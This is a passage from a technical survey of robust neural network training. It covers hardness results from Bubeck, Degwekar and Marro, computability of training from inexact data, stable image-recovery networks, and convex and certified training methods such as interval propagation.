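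Wang and colleagues' result concerns tight bounds on every box for arbitrary functions. A robust classifier needs much less, only bounds good enough to establish the right class near the data. Their theorem rules out a universal conversion method, but training may still produce certifiable networks for particular data.

### When accuracy is easy to learn and robustness is hard

Robustness on new data can be hard to learn even if a small robust network exists. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known methods fail to find robust classifiers:

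1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much data.
3. Finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They argue against the second reason. If some classifier in a finite family is robust, the number of examples needed to find a robust one grows only with the logarithm of the family's size. For networks with $p$ weights of 32 bits each, this logarithm is proportional to $p$. But finding one this way requires comparing the robust loss of all the classifiers, and there are up to $2^{32p}$ of them.

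To show that the third reason is possible, they construct a task in which a simple linear classifier is accurate and a robust classifier exists, but any algorithm that relies on statistical averages of the data needs exponentially many averages to find a robust classifier. This result applies to gradient descent and most other standard methods, but there are exceptions, such as nearest-neighbour classification. They still believe the task is hard for all efficient algorithms.

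Cryptography gives hardness results for all efficient algorithms, but they rest on unproved assumptions. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, give a construction with three ingredients:

- A secret key determines a function $F$ that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its values from coin flips.
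- An example of class 0 contains a random string $x$ followed by $F(x)$. An example of class 1 contains $x$ followed by the opposite bit. An error-correcting code stores both parts with enough redundancy to recover them after an attacker flips up to an eighth of the bits.
- One more bit at the front gives the class.

For example, if $x$ is 1011 and $F(x)=0$, the class-0 example is 0 followed by the encoding of 10110, and the class-1 example is 1 followed by the encoding of 10111.

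A classifier that reads only the first bit is easy to learn and perfectly accurate, but an attacker can overwrite that bit. A classifier with the key can ignore the first bit, decode the rest and compare the last bit with $F(x)$. This method is fast and robust. A learner without the key would have to predict $F$ on new strings. Once the attacker has overwritten the first bit, no efficiently learned classifier does noticeably better than chance.

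The first bit plays the same role as the tiny second coordinate in Bastounis and colleagues' 2021 problem. The difference is that a small robust network exists here, but training cannot find it efficiently.

The construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe that they exist, but this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) had already obtained a similar result in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, using a more specific assumption from number theory. Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the fast robust classifier in that earlier task can handle only a few flipped bits, because it tries every combination of flips. There are about 166 million ways to flip three of 1,000 bits, but about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to flip ten.

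Degwekar and colleagues also consider the case where $F$ is hard for everyone to compute, even on typical inputs. Reading the first bit is then still accurate, and a robust classifier still exists, but no robust classifier runs efficiently. The original list of four reasons did not include this possibility.

### Hardness can also protect a classifier

Attackers have limited computing power too. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs classification problems in which harmful perturbations exist but efficient attackers can rarely find them. According to Marro and Lombardi, the main idea is to require each input to carry a valid cryptographic signature, which an attacker cannot forge.

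Marro and Lombardi propose checking each input when it arrives. Their method, Counter-Attack, searches for a perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ that changes the network's answer, and flags the input if it finds one. Suppose an attacker changes the answer by moving $x$ to a point $x'$ at most $\epsilon$ away. Moving $x'$ back to $x$ is a perturbation of the same size that also changes the answer, so an exact search always flags $x'$.

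An attacker who may move inputs further than $\epsilon$ has to find a misclassified input for which the network gives the same answer everywhere within $\epsilon$. This problem has the form "there is a perturbation such that, for all further perturbations, ...", and Marro and Lombardi prove that it is Σ₂P-complete. The defender's check is only NP-hard, so the defender now has the easier problem. They caution that the attack may be easy in practice if the attacker's radius is much larger than $\epsilon$.

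This method detects fragile answers but does not make the network more robust. With $\epsilon=0.2$, it would flag every data point under rule B and none under rule A. A person or a slower model would have to handle the flagged inputs, so the method is of little use unless the network is already robust at most inputs.

### What the results mean in practice

Marro and Lombardi think that the gap between NP and Σ₂P helps explain why attackers so often break new defences. They acknowledge that their theorems cover only the worst case and that they chose their networks without considering how likely these are to arise in practice. They argue partly by analogy with logic, where "there is, for all" formulas are much harder to solve in practice than ordinary satisfiability problems.

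Their experiments suggest that worst-case complexity is a poor guide to typical networks. They compared standard attacks with an exact solver on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, using roughly 2,300 images from each data set. On average, the smallest harmful perturbation the attacks found was only 4.1% larger than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.2% larger on CIFAR-10. A faster version of the attacks was about as accurate and took around eight hours on one desktop computer, while the full comparison with the exact solver took about 45,000 core-hours.

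The averages exclude the 12% of MNIST examples and 16% of CIFAR-10 examples for which the solver did not reach an exact answer, so they may leave out the hardest cases. Larger networks may also behave differently. Still, simple searches came close to the optimum here even though the attack problem is NP-complete. The Σ₂P-completeness of robust training is therefore weak evidence that training real networks must be hard. Some defences also fail for the simpler reason that their designers tested them only against weak attacks, as with the network that Mądry and colleagues trained only against one-step attacks.

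The cryptographic results are similarly limited, because nobody expects photographs to contain secret keys. Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their sense, would yield one-way functions, and that some such tasks would also yield a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if ordinary image classification did that. They tentatively conclude that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can probably find it, even if nobody has discovered the algorithm yet.

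They warn that their definition of "hard to learn" is demanding, which weakens this argument. A task counts as hard only if a single efficient attack makes every efficiently learned classifier no better than guessing. CIFAR-10 is not hard by this definition, because the best networks reach about 75% robust accuracy, though this figure is not certified, and guessing among the ten classes would give only 10%. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect an efficient algorithm to find a network that is also robust on the remaining quarter of the images.

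## Can training be computed from inexact data?

Some ordinary training problems have solutions that an algorithm cannot find, even with unlimited time, if it can read the data only approximately. Robust training tolerates inexact data better, because an algorithm can compensate by accepting a slightly smaller radius.

### Reading numbers to any requested accuracy

Standard computer arithmetic stores 1/3 as a binary fraction that is too small by about $2\times10^{-17}$. More digits would shrink this error but not remove it, because 1/3 has no finite binary expansion. Rounding during a calculation adds further errors, which often have the same effect as a small change to the input.

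In their 2021 paper on adversarial attacks, Bastounis and colleagues assume that an algorithm can access the training inputs only through approximations. It can request each number to within $2^{-k}$ for any $k$, and can choose $k$ as it runs. It must stop after finitely many requests and succeed whichever valid approximations it receives.

In this model, no algorithm can decide whether a number is exactly zero. Suppose the number is zero and every reply is 0. An algorithm that stops and answers "zero" has read the number only to within some $2^{-k}$. The same replies are valid for the number $2^{-k}$, so the algorithm would wrongly answer "zero" for that number too. If the number is not zero, an algorithm can eventually detect this, but there is no limit on how long it may take.

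### Minimisers that no algorithm can compute

Bastounis and colleagues prove that training can depend on a question of this kind. Their theorem concerns ordinary training, without perturbations, and the choices again come in a fixed order:

1. Choose a labelling rule from the family in their theorem on fixed architectures, any architecture with hidden layers of widths $N_1,\dots,N_{L-1}$, and a number of training points $r\ge3(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)$.
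2. Choose a loss and a tolerance $\epsilon$ such that a loss of at most $\epsilon$ keeps every output within $\hat\epsilon<\tfrac12$ of its label.
3. Choose any randomised algorithm and any probability $p<\tfrac12$.

The algorithm then fails on infinitely many training sets. For each of them, some network $\phi$ with the chosen architecture approximately minimises the loss. The algorithm only has to estimate the outputs $\phi(x_1),\dots,\phi(x_r)$ of one such network, but with probability above $p$ its estimate is off by at least $\tfrac14-\tfrac34\hat\epsilon$, whichever approximate minimiser we compare it with. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee a probability of success above one half on every training set.

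For example, a network might have one hidden layer of two neurons and nine training points. A mean squared error of at most 0.0001 keeps every output within 0.03 of its label, so the algorithm's error is at least 0.2275. The training points are not unusually close together, and the true class is constant within about 0.0006 of each point. The bound holds even if the algorithm is given the labelling rule in advance.

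### A jump at zero

The proof uses the same points as the theorem on fixed architectures. In the six-point version, the networks have two hidden neurons, and each point's second coordinate is 0 for class 0 and $\delta$ for class 1.

An arbitrarily small change in the data can determine whether a perfect fit exists. If $\delta$ is positive, however small, the neuron $\rho(x_2/\delta)$ fits all six points perfectly. If $\delta$ is zero, every network of this size is off by at least 1/2 on at least one point, so the lowest possible mean squared error rises from 0 to at least 1/24.

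An algorithm given the data for $\delta=0$ stops after reading them to some finite accuracy. For a small enough positive $\delta$, it could receive the same approximations, and it would then return the same six numbers. But the correct outputs for $\delta=0$ and for a positive $\delta$ differ by at least $\tfrac12-\hat\epsilon$ at some point, so the algorithm is wrong by at least half of that in one of the two cases. Randomness doesn't help much. If a randomised algorithm is right for $\delta=0$ with probability 0.7, then for a small enough positive $\delta$ it gives those same answers, which are now wrong, with probability close to 0.7.

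Bastounis and colleagues point out that an algorithm would still fail if it could instantly solve the training problem for every approximation it received, so the argument does not depend on poor local minima. The algorithm fails because the training problem is not robust. Its solution can change completely when the data change slightly, which is the training-data sensitivity described at the start.

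The theorem rules out a method that works on every training set, but gives little indication of how often a method must fail. In the six-point family, an algorithm that returned the labels would be right for every positive $\delta$ and wrong only at $\delta=0$.

Two extra assumptions remove the obstacle. The first is a bound on the weights. The neuron $\rho(x_2/\delta)$ needs a weight of $1/\delta$, which grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. Under a fixed bound, a small change in the data changes every network's outputs only slightly, so the lowest possible loss no longer jumps. An algorithm can then read the data accurately enough, try a fine grid of weights and return an approximate minimiser.

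The second is a promise that a perfect fit exists. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) consider data generated by an unknown network with the given architecture. They prove that an algorithm can then fit all the training points to within any fixed tolerance, by listing networks and testing each on increasingly accurate data until one passes. For the six points, such a search ends for every positive $\delta$ but runs forever at $\delta=0$. Even with this promise, finding the original network exactly is impossible in general. For every learning algorithm, they construct a network that the algorithm cannot recover from any data set of a given size.

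### The same barrier in linear optimisation

Even linear problems, the easiest in robust optimisation, can have solutions that no algorithm can compute from inexact data. In 1998, the mathematician Stephen Smale asked in the ninth of his problems for the next century whether an algorithm working with real numbers can solve systems of linear inequalities in polynomial time. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem*, study a version with inexact data, for linear problems and the lasso among others. An answer has $K$ correct digits if it lies within $10^{-K}$ of a true minimiser. For every $K\ge3$, they find a class of inputs with three properties:

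- No algorithm achieves $K$ correct digits on every input, and no randomised algorithm does so with a probability above one half.
- Some algorithm achieves $K-1$ correct digits on every input, but no time limit covers all inputs, even those of one fixed size.
- Some algorithm achieves $K-2$ correct digits in time polynomial in the number of variables.

One of their examples shows where the difficulty comes from:

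$$\min\;x_1+x_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1+(1-\delta)x_2=1,\quad x_1,x_2\ge0.$$

If $\delta$ is slightly positive, the only minimiser is $(1,0)$. If it is slightly negative, the minimiser is close to $(0,1)$. If it is zero, every point between the two is optimal. An algorithm that receives the data for $\delta=0$ returns an answer at least 0.7 away from $(1,0)$ or from $(0,1)$. A tiny $\delta$ of the appropriate sign puts the true solution at or near that distant point, and the algorithm cannot distinguish this $\delta$ from zero using inexact data.

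Two scaled copies of this problem are enough to reproduce the pattern for $K=3$. Replace the 1 on the right-hand side by 0.1 or 0.01, and let $\delta$ lie between −0.01 and 0.01:

| Right-hand side | Can $\delta$ be zero? | 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | No | Easy | Possible, but no time limit holds | Possible, but no time limit holds |
| 0.01 | Yes | Easy | Easy | Impossible |

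"Easy" means that the point halfway between the two candidates is accurate enough. In the first row, an algorithm that needs more digits has to find the sign of $\delta$. It always succeeds eventually, but takes longer the closer $\delta$ is to zero. In the second row, $\delta$ may be zero, and then it has no sign to find. For a class that contains both kinds of problem, an algorithm can therefore compute one digit quickly and two digits given enough time, but no algorithm can compute three.

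The best probability of success rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if a randomised algorithm may sometimes run forever. In the example, the algorithm can answer $(1,0)$ with probability 1/3, answer $(0,1)$ with probability 1/3, and otherwise wait until it has determined the sign of $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, one of the two immediate answers is right and so is the answer after waiting, so the algorithm succeeds with probability 2/3. If $\delta$ is zero, both immediate answers are right but the wait never ends, so the probability is again 2/3.

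Bastounis and colleagues also tested MATLAB's solvers. For $\delta=2^{-26}$, about $1.5\times10^{-8}$, two of the three methods for linear problems returned the wrong corner, an error of 1.4, but all three reported success. On a lasso problem with two variables, the solver with the strictest settings took 23 minutes for $\delta=2^{-15}$ and had not finished after 12 hours for $\delta=2^{-20}$. These tests show how delicate such problems are in practice, but they don't demonstrate the theorem, because a computer can store $1-2^{-26}$ exactly and a solver using exact arithmetic would have found the right corner.

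The usual warning signs, large condition numbers, may also be absent. Condition numbers measure sensitivity to the data in various ways, and those that Bastounis and colleagues consider are all at most 179 for the inputs behind the first two results.

### Minimisers and objective values

These results concern the distance to a minimiser, but the objective value is much easier to compute accurately. In the MATLAB example, the objective value is about 1.000000015 at the wrong corner and 1 at the right one. The efficient methods for robust linear problems guarantee a nearly optimal value, so the new results do not contradict them.

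For stable networks, it is also the loss value that matters, because a low enough robust loss guarantees stability however far the weights are from those of any particular minimiser. The companion result is therefore less of a problem for robust training than it may seem. The jump in the six-point problem is more serious, because the lowest possible loss itself changes abruptly.

### How an uncertainty radius helps

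A positive radius makes it possible to absorb errors in the data. Suppose an algorithm reads every training input $x_i$ to within $\eta$ and obtains $\tilde x_i$. Write $B(x,r)$ for the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. By the triangle inequality,

$$B(x_i,\epsilon-\eta)\subseteq B(\tilde x_i,\epsilon)\subseteq B(x_i,\epsilon+\eta).$$

The worst case over a larger ball is at least as bad. Let $R_r(\phi)$ be the robust loss of a network on the true data at radius $r$, and $\tilde R_r(\phi)$ its robust loss on the approximate data. Then every network satisfies

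$$R_{\epsilon-\eta}(\phi)\le\tilde R_\epsilon(\phi)\le R_{\epsilon+\eta}(\phi).$$

Now solve the robust problem for the approximate data at radius $\epsilon$. There are two possible results:

- Some network is correct throughout all the approximate balls. It is then correct within $\epsilon-\eta$ of every true data point.
- No network with this architecture is. Then none is correct within $\epsilon+\eta$ of every true data point either.

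If the radius is 8/255 and the data are accurate to one millionth, the radius shrinks by about 0.003%. Ordinary training corresponds to a radius of zero, which cannot be reduced.

The six-point problem still has a jump, but with a radius of 0.001 and two hidden neurons, it occurs at $\delta=0.002$ instead of $\delta=0$. When $\delta\le 0.002$, the balls around all six points meet the line $x_2=\delta/2$, where the labels alternate, so the robust loss is at least 0.042. When $\delta>0.002$, two neurons can form a steep ramp in $x_2$ that separates the classes with zero robust loss. No algorithm can determine from inexact data whether $\delta$ is exactly 0.002 or slightly more. But in either case, an algorithm can find a network that is stable to radius 0.000999, which is good enough in practice.

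The algorithm must then solve the robust problem for the approximate data, which it can handle exactly because they are rational numbers. For a fixed architecture with ReLU neurons, the condition "there are weights such that, for all inputs in the balls, the answer is correct" can be written using only polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, the neuron $y=\rho(t)$ is the solution of $y\ge0$, $y\ge t$ and $y(y-t)=0$. Alfred Tarski's method of quantifier elimination can decide every statement of this form and find suitable weights if they exist. The same works for the squared loss and any other loss that polynomial equations and inequalities can describe. Robust training with a fixed architecture is therefore computable, up to an arbitrarily small change of radius. This approach is inefficient because general methods for quantifier elimination take time at least exponential in the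 number of variables, and every weight is a variable.

If the architecture may grow with the data, Yu and colleagues' construction is also a fast method. It works for any radius below $\lambda/2$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest distance between points of different classes. If each approximate point is within $\eta$ of the true one, applying the construction to the approximate points with radius $\mu+\eta$ gives a radius of $\mu$ around the true points, provided that $\mu+2\eta<\lambda/2$. For $\lambda=0.1$ and $\mu=0.04$, reading each number to within $2^{-8}$ is accurate enough. The required accuracy grows without limit only as $\mu$ approaches $\lambda/2$.

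So for a finite data set with separated classes, inexact data do not prevent an algorithm from finding a stable, accurate network. The argument does not cover robustness on new inputs. *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning* (2024) studies computability when a learner sees random examples and has to be robust on future ones.

### Stable networks for recovering images

Networks that reconstruct images raise the same issue. A magnetic resonance scanner records fewer numbers than the image has pixels, giving measurements $y=Ax+e$, where $x$ is the image, $e$ is noise and the matrix $A$ has fewer rows than columns. One standard method uses the lasso or a close relative to find a sparse image that fits the measurements. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2021) proves that some networks can carry out this method accurately, but that training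 them involves the same three levels of difficulty found for linear problems. For some classes of problems, no algorithm can train a network to $K$ correct digits. Training to $K-1$ digits is possible but can require arbitrarily many training data, while $K-2$ digits need only a fixed number. This count includes copies of the same measurements at increasing accuracy, so a need for arbitrarily many data is a need for arbitrarily accurate measurements.

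Colbrook's *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* gives a numerical example with 20 unknowns, 19 measurements and 8,000 training samples. For a problem designed so that $K=1$, two types of network had errors of about 0.30 and 0.26, both above the required 0.1. Reading the data to within $2^{-30}$ instead of $2^{-10}$ made almost no difference. For $K=6$, the errors were about $3\times10^{-6}$ and $1.5\times10^{-6}$, again slightly above the target.

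A further condition on $A$ makes stable networks computable. Roughly, two clearly different sparse images must produce clearly different measurements. The formal version, the robust null space property, ensures that an image with a nearly optimal objective value is also close to the true image, up to a small error. It therefore closes the gap between values and minimisers. Under this condition, Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that constructs networks called FIRENETs, which satisfy

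$$\|\phi_n(y)-x\|_2\le C\,(\tau+e^{-n}).$$

The number of layers is proportional to $n$, $C$ is a constant, and $\tau$ bounds the measurement noise plus the distance from $x$ to the nearest suitably sparse image. Each extra layer reduces the second term by a fixed factor, so high accuracy doesn't require a very deep network. The first term remains, and some such limit is unavoidable. For basis pursuit, a relative of the lasso, Bastounis and colleagues show that even with this property, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get closer to a minimiser than about half the allowed noise level. This limit hardly matters in practice, since digits below the noise level carry little information about the image.

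Without such a condition, stability and accuracy can conflict. Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner records only $x_1+0.999x_2$. The images $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give the measurements 1 and 0.999. A network that recovers both must change its output by 1.4 when the measurement changes by 0.001. Adversarial training against changes of that size would push the network towards one answer for both images, and any single answer is at least 0.7 away from one of them. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* uses a similar argument to explain why adversarial training may perform poorly on such problems. It also describes a network, trained on images of ellipses, that was quite stable but almost erased a detail unlike any in its training images. FIRENETs withstood the worst perturbations the researchers could find.

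FIRENETs are good evidence that stable networks can be computed for a problem of practical importance. This evidence does not carry over directly to classification, because FIRENETs imitate the steps of a known optimisation algorithm, and no comparable algorithm is available for tasks such as telling cats from dogs.

### Rounding the data first

Practical systems usually round numbers to a fixed grid (quantisation). On a grid, an algorithm can read every number exactly and test whether a network fits the data. Boche and colleagues prove that if a network with weights on the grid generated the data, an algorithm can find a network with the same architecture that reproduces every training label exactly. It can do this by trying the possible weights one by one, so this is again a result about computability and does not provide a practical training method.

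Each colour value in a digital photograph is a whole number from 0 to 255, so an algorithm can read a training set of photographs exactly. The impossibility theorem does not apply to the recorded data, so it is much less relevant to ordinary image classification than to problems whose data are physical measurements.

When the true data are continuous, rounding can change the problem. Suppose we round the six points to three decimal places. Then $\delta=0.0004$ becomes 0, and the two-neuron network that fitted the original data has no counterpart for the rounded data. If $\delta=0.0006$, it becomes 0.001 and a perfect fit still exists. Boche and colleagues prove more generally that if a function is not computable from inexact inputs, no algorithm can always recognise whether rounding the input has changed the function's value by more than a small tolerance. This limitation applies even to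 rule A, the sign of $x_1$, because no algorithm can reliably classify inputs at or arbitrarily near $x_1=0$.

A stability requirement makes this much less of a problem because it keeps the data points away from the boundary. Rounding to three decimal places moves each coordinate by at most 0.0005. A network that is correct within an $\ell^\infty$ distance of 0.01 of every rounded point is therefore correct within 0.0095 of every original one, so there is no need to check which points the rounding affected.

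## Which robust training problems can be solved or bounded efficiently?

Quantifier elimination can solve robust training for a fixed architecture, but it is far too slow to use. Each faster method restricts the network to one hidden layer, replaces the worst case with an upper bound, assumes that ordinary training works well, or limits the average perturbation instead of the largest one.

### Convex training of ReLU networks

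Training a network with one hidden layer is not convex in the weights, partly because different weights can give the same function. For example, when $a$ is positive, the earlier network $a\,\rho(wx)$ equals $\rho(vx)$ with $v=aw$. The weights $(4,0.25)$ and $(0.25,4)$ both give $v=1$, so they are the same solution in terms of $v$.

The ReLU is the other obstacle. Each neuron is active on some training examples and inactive on the rest, and this list is its activation pattern. Once we fix the pattern, the neuron's outputs on the training examples are linear in its weights. In 2020, Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen used this to turn ordinary training into a convex problem. They list all $P$ possible patterns and give each one two weight vectors, $v_i$ for a neuron with a positive output weight and $w_i$ for one with a negative output weight:

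$$\min_{v,w}\;\ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^P D_iX(v_i-w_i),\,y\Big)+\beta\sum_{i=1}^P\big(\|v_i\|_2+\|w_i\|_2\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge0,\quad(2D_i-I)Xw_i\ge0\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The rows of $X$ are the $n$ training inputs, and $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example on which pattern $i$ is active. The constraints ensure that each weight vector produces its pattern. For a convex loss $\ell$, this problem has the same minimum as ordinary training with a penalty of $\beta/2$ times the sum of the squared weights, if the network is wide enough (a width of $n+1$ always suffices).

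The solving time depends mainly on the number of patterns. If the $n$ inputs span $r$ dimensions, there can be up to $2r(e(n-1)/r)^r$ patterns, and the solving time contains the factor $(n/r)^{3r}$. This factor is polynomial in the number of examples but exponential in the dimension. For 1,000 examples in ten dimensions, it is $10^{60}$.

Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, extended this approach to robust training. A perturbation can switch a neuron on or off, and the convex formula then no longer describes the network. They prevent this by requiring every neuron to keep its pattern throughout all the balls. For $\ell^\infty$ perturbations of up to $\epsilon$, the constraint on $v_i$ becomes

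$$(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ge\epsilon\|v_i\|_1,$$

and the constraint on $w_i$ changes in the same way. The network is now linear inside each ball, so its worst-case hinge loss has the same form as for a linear classifier:

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\max\big(0,\;1-y_k\,x_k^\top\theta_k+\epsilon\|\theta_k\|_1\big).$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the sum of $v_i-w_i$ over the patterns that are active on example $k$.

This formula gives the exact robust hinge loss on the training data for the network that the convex problem returns, so it also provides a certificate. However, a better network might contain neurons that switch inside a ball, so the minimum of the convex problem is only an upper bound on the minimum of the original robust problem.

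Requiring that no perturbation switch any neuron on or off is a severe restriction in high dimension. Suppose the inputs are 784 independent pixels with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a neuron with random weights is active on half of the images. A perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel can then switch this neuron on about 98% of the images. Real pixels are correlated, and training can find better weights than random ones, but the boundary where each neuron switches must still avoid the perturbation ball around every training image. If only neurons that are always on or always off satisfy this constraint, the network is no better than a linear classifier.

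Bai and colleagues reduce the number of patterns by sampling them at random. They prove that if the sample is large enough, one further random pattern is unlikely to lower the loss. For 600 examples, about 12,000 patterns give 90% confidence that the next pattern has at most a 10% chance of lowering it. This guarantee doesn't bound the distance from the optimum, because many unlikely patterns could still together lower the loss a lot.

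In practice, the experiments used far fewer patterns. In a test of ordinary training with 40 points in the plane, the loss barely improved beyond 128 patterns. The paper compares 128 with an upper bound of 11,239, but 40 points in general position have only about 80 patterns, or 1,562 if the neurons have bias terms.

Bai and colleagues' largest robust test on images used 600 CIFAR-10 pictures of birds and ships, each reduced to 147 inputs, with 36 sampled activation patterns and at most 72 neurons. They report that their convex method was more accurate than standard adversarial training, both with and without an attack. It also reached a lower training objective, even though it solves a more restricted problem, which suggests that adversarial training fell well short of the best network. With only 36 patterns, though, the convex method's result need not be close to the best either.

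Ordinary training with this approach can handle larger problems. On 11,809 MNIST images of the digits 2 and 8, a specialised algorithm reached 98.90% accuracy in 802 seconds, while gradient descent reached 98.86% in 74 seconds. A general-purpose convex solver needed over four hours and found a much lower training loss, but its network was only 71% accurate on new images.

### Exact robust training with quadratic neurons

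If the ReLU is replaced by a quadratic function, robust training with one hidden layer has an exact and tractable solution. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, use

$$\sigma(t)=0.09\,t^2+0.5\,t+0.47,$$

which roughly follows the ReLU near zero. The network's output is then a quadratic function of its input. With $\ell^2$ perturbations, finding the worst case means minimising one quadratic function over one ball, and the S-lemma handles this exactly.

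For example, suppose that a perturbation $\delta$ of a "plus" point changes the output to $0.5+0.4\delta-\delta^2$, and that $\delta$ may range from −0.5 to 0.5. The lowest output is 0.05, at $\delta=-0.5$. The multiplier 1.4 proves this, because

$$0.5+0.4\delta-\delta^2-0.05-1.4\,(0.25-\delta^2)=0.4\,(\delta+0.5)^2\ge0.$$

In the full problem, each training example has its own multiplier, and a semidefinite constraint replaces this inequality. Two further matrices describe the network. Kuelbs and colleagues prove that this problem has the same minimum as the original robust problem if the network is wide enough. A width of $2(d+1)$ always suffices for $d$ inputs. They assume a convex loss that never rises with the margin, hidden weight vectors of length 1 and a penalty on the absolute values of the output weights.

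The problem can be solved in polynomial time, but it quickly becomes large. Each example adds a constraint on a matrix with $d+1$ rows and columns. For CIFAR-10, that means 50,000 matrices with about 4.7 million distinct entries each.

A more basic limitation is that even the best robust quadratic network, which the method finds, may be poor, because quadratic networks cannot represent many classifiers. A quadratic function changes sign at most twice along any line, but the perturbed points in the six-point problem require five changes, so no quadratic network of any width can be both accurate and stable on that problem.

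On a small breast cancer data set, robust and ordinary training both gave 99.3% clean accuracy, but under a one-step attack of size 0.9, the robust network was 76% accurate and the ordinary one 15%. When the training radius exceeded about 2.3, the robust network predicted the larger class for every input, as rule C does.

Kuelbs and colleagues also retrained the last two layers of a deep CIFAR-10 network. They used gradient methods, and for ReLU they replaced the constraints with penalties, so the exact guarantee no longer applies. With all the training images, the ReLU version was 92% accurate on clean images and 40% accurate under attacks of 8/255, compared with 94% and 17% for the original network. The attack was probably weak, since Mądry and colleagues' ordinary network did much worse under a stronger one. The radius in this experiment applies to the features that enter the last two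 layers, so it would give a guarantee for pixels only if we could also bound how much the earlier layers amplify a change.

### Bounding the worst case in deeper networks

For deeper networks, certified training replaces the worst-case loss with an upper bound. This is a safe approximation in the sense of robust optimisation.

Interval analysis, also called interval propagation, gives the cheapest of these bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods. Each layer receives a box with centre $\mu$ and radius $r$, where $r$ lists how far each coordinate can move. An affine layer with matrix $W$ and constants $b$ turns these into

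$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on the lower and upper ends of each interval separately.

Consider a network with two hidden neurons,

$$f(x)=\rho(x_1+x_2)-\rho(x_1-x_2)-0.4,$$

at the "plus" point $(1,1)$, with $\ell^\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.5:

1. The first neuron's input has centre 2 and radius 1, so it lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always active, and its output lies in the same range.
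2. The second neuron's input has centre 0 and radius 1, so it lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU turns this into an output between 0 and 1.
3. The lowest possible value of $f$ is therefore at least $1-1-0.4=-0.4$.

This bound is negative, so it doesn't certify the point. The true minimum is 0.6. The bound is lower because it combines the lowest $x_1+x_2$ with the highest $x_1-x_2$, and no single input gives both.

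Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, keep more of the connection between neurons. They enclose all the outputs that perturbed inputs can produce in a larger convex set. For a neuron whose input $t$ lies between −1 and 1, the upper edge of this relaxation is the straight line $\rho(t)\le(t+1)/2$. In the example, this gives

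$$f(x)\ge x_1+x_2-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2+1)-0.4=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac32x_2-0.9\ge0.1,$$

which certifies the point. With many neurons, the relaxed worst case is a linear problem. By duality, any feasible dual solution gives a valid bound, so training can use the bound without solving each linear problem exactly.

The same certificate can check inputs as they arrive, like Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack but without an NP-hard search. Wong and Kolter note that it flags every adversarial example within the allowed distance but may also flag harmless inputs.

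Training on a bound also changes the network so that the bound becomes tighter. For example, replacing $\rho(x_1-x_2)$ with $\rho(x_1-x_2-1)$ keeps the second neuron inactive throughout the box, so interval propagation gives exactly 0.6. Certified training can therefore succeed even though no efficient method can convert every network into one with tight interval bounds. However, it leaves the network less freedom near the data.

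With more than two classes, the bound must cover the difference between the correct class's score and every other class's score, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes. If all these differences stay positive, the predicted class cannot change.

### Using the corners of the $\ell^1$ ball

Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, apply robust optimisation more directly. The worst score difference is a maximum of weighted ReLU terms. Those with positive weights are convex in the perturbation, and those with negative weights are concave. For any number $t$ between 0 and 1,

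$$-\rho(z)\le -t\,z,$$

so a linear function can replace each concave term. The result is a convex upper bound, so the method only has to check the $2d$ corners of the $\ell^1$ ball, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

For the two-neuron network with an $\ell^1$ radius of 0.5, the corners of the ball are $(1.5,1)$, $(0.5,1)$, $(1,1.5)$ and $(1,0.5)$. The method gives a lower bound of 0.6 on the output, which is exact because the neuron that the method makes linear is active throughout the ball. The ball around each image has 1,568 corners for MNIST and 6,144 for CIFAR-10. The method extends to deeper networks, but not to $\ell^\infty$ balls, which have far too many corners.

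A faster method from the same paper replaces the network's scores with linear approximations. It often gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss but does not guarantee one. For $\ell^\infty$ perturbations of size 1, the estimate exceeded the loss found by an attack in only 79% of cases. The true worst case may be higher than the attack found, so the estimate may be an upper bound even less often.

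The table compares training on the guaranteed bound with adversarial training for networks with three hidden layers of 200 neurons. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the guaranteed bound proves safe, and attacked accuracy is the lower of the accuracies under two attacks.

| Data set | $\ell^1$ radius | Bound training: certified | Bound training: attacked | Adversarial training: certified | Adversarial training: attacked |
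| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 2.8 | 97.1% | 97.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% |
| MNIST | 28 | 75.0% | 91.8% | 11.6% | 93.9% |
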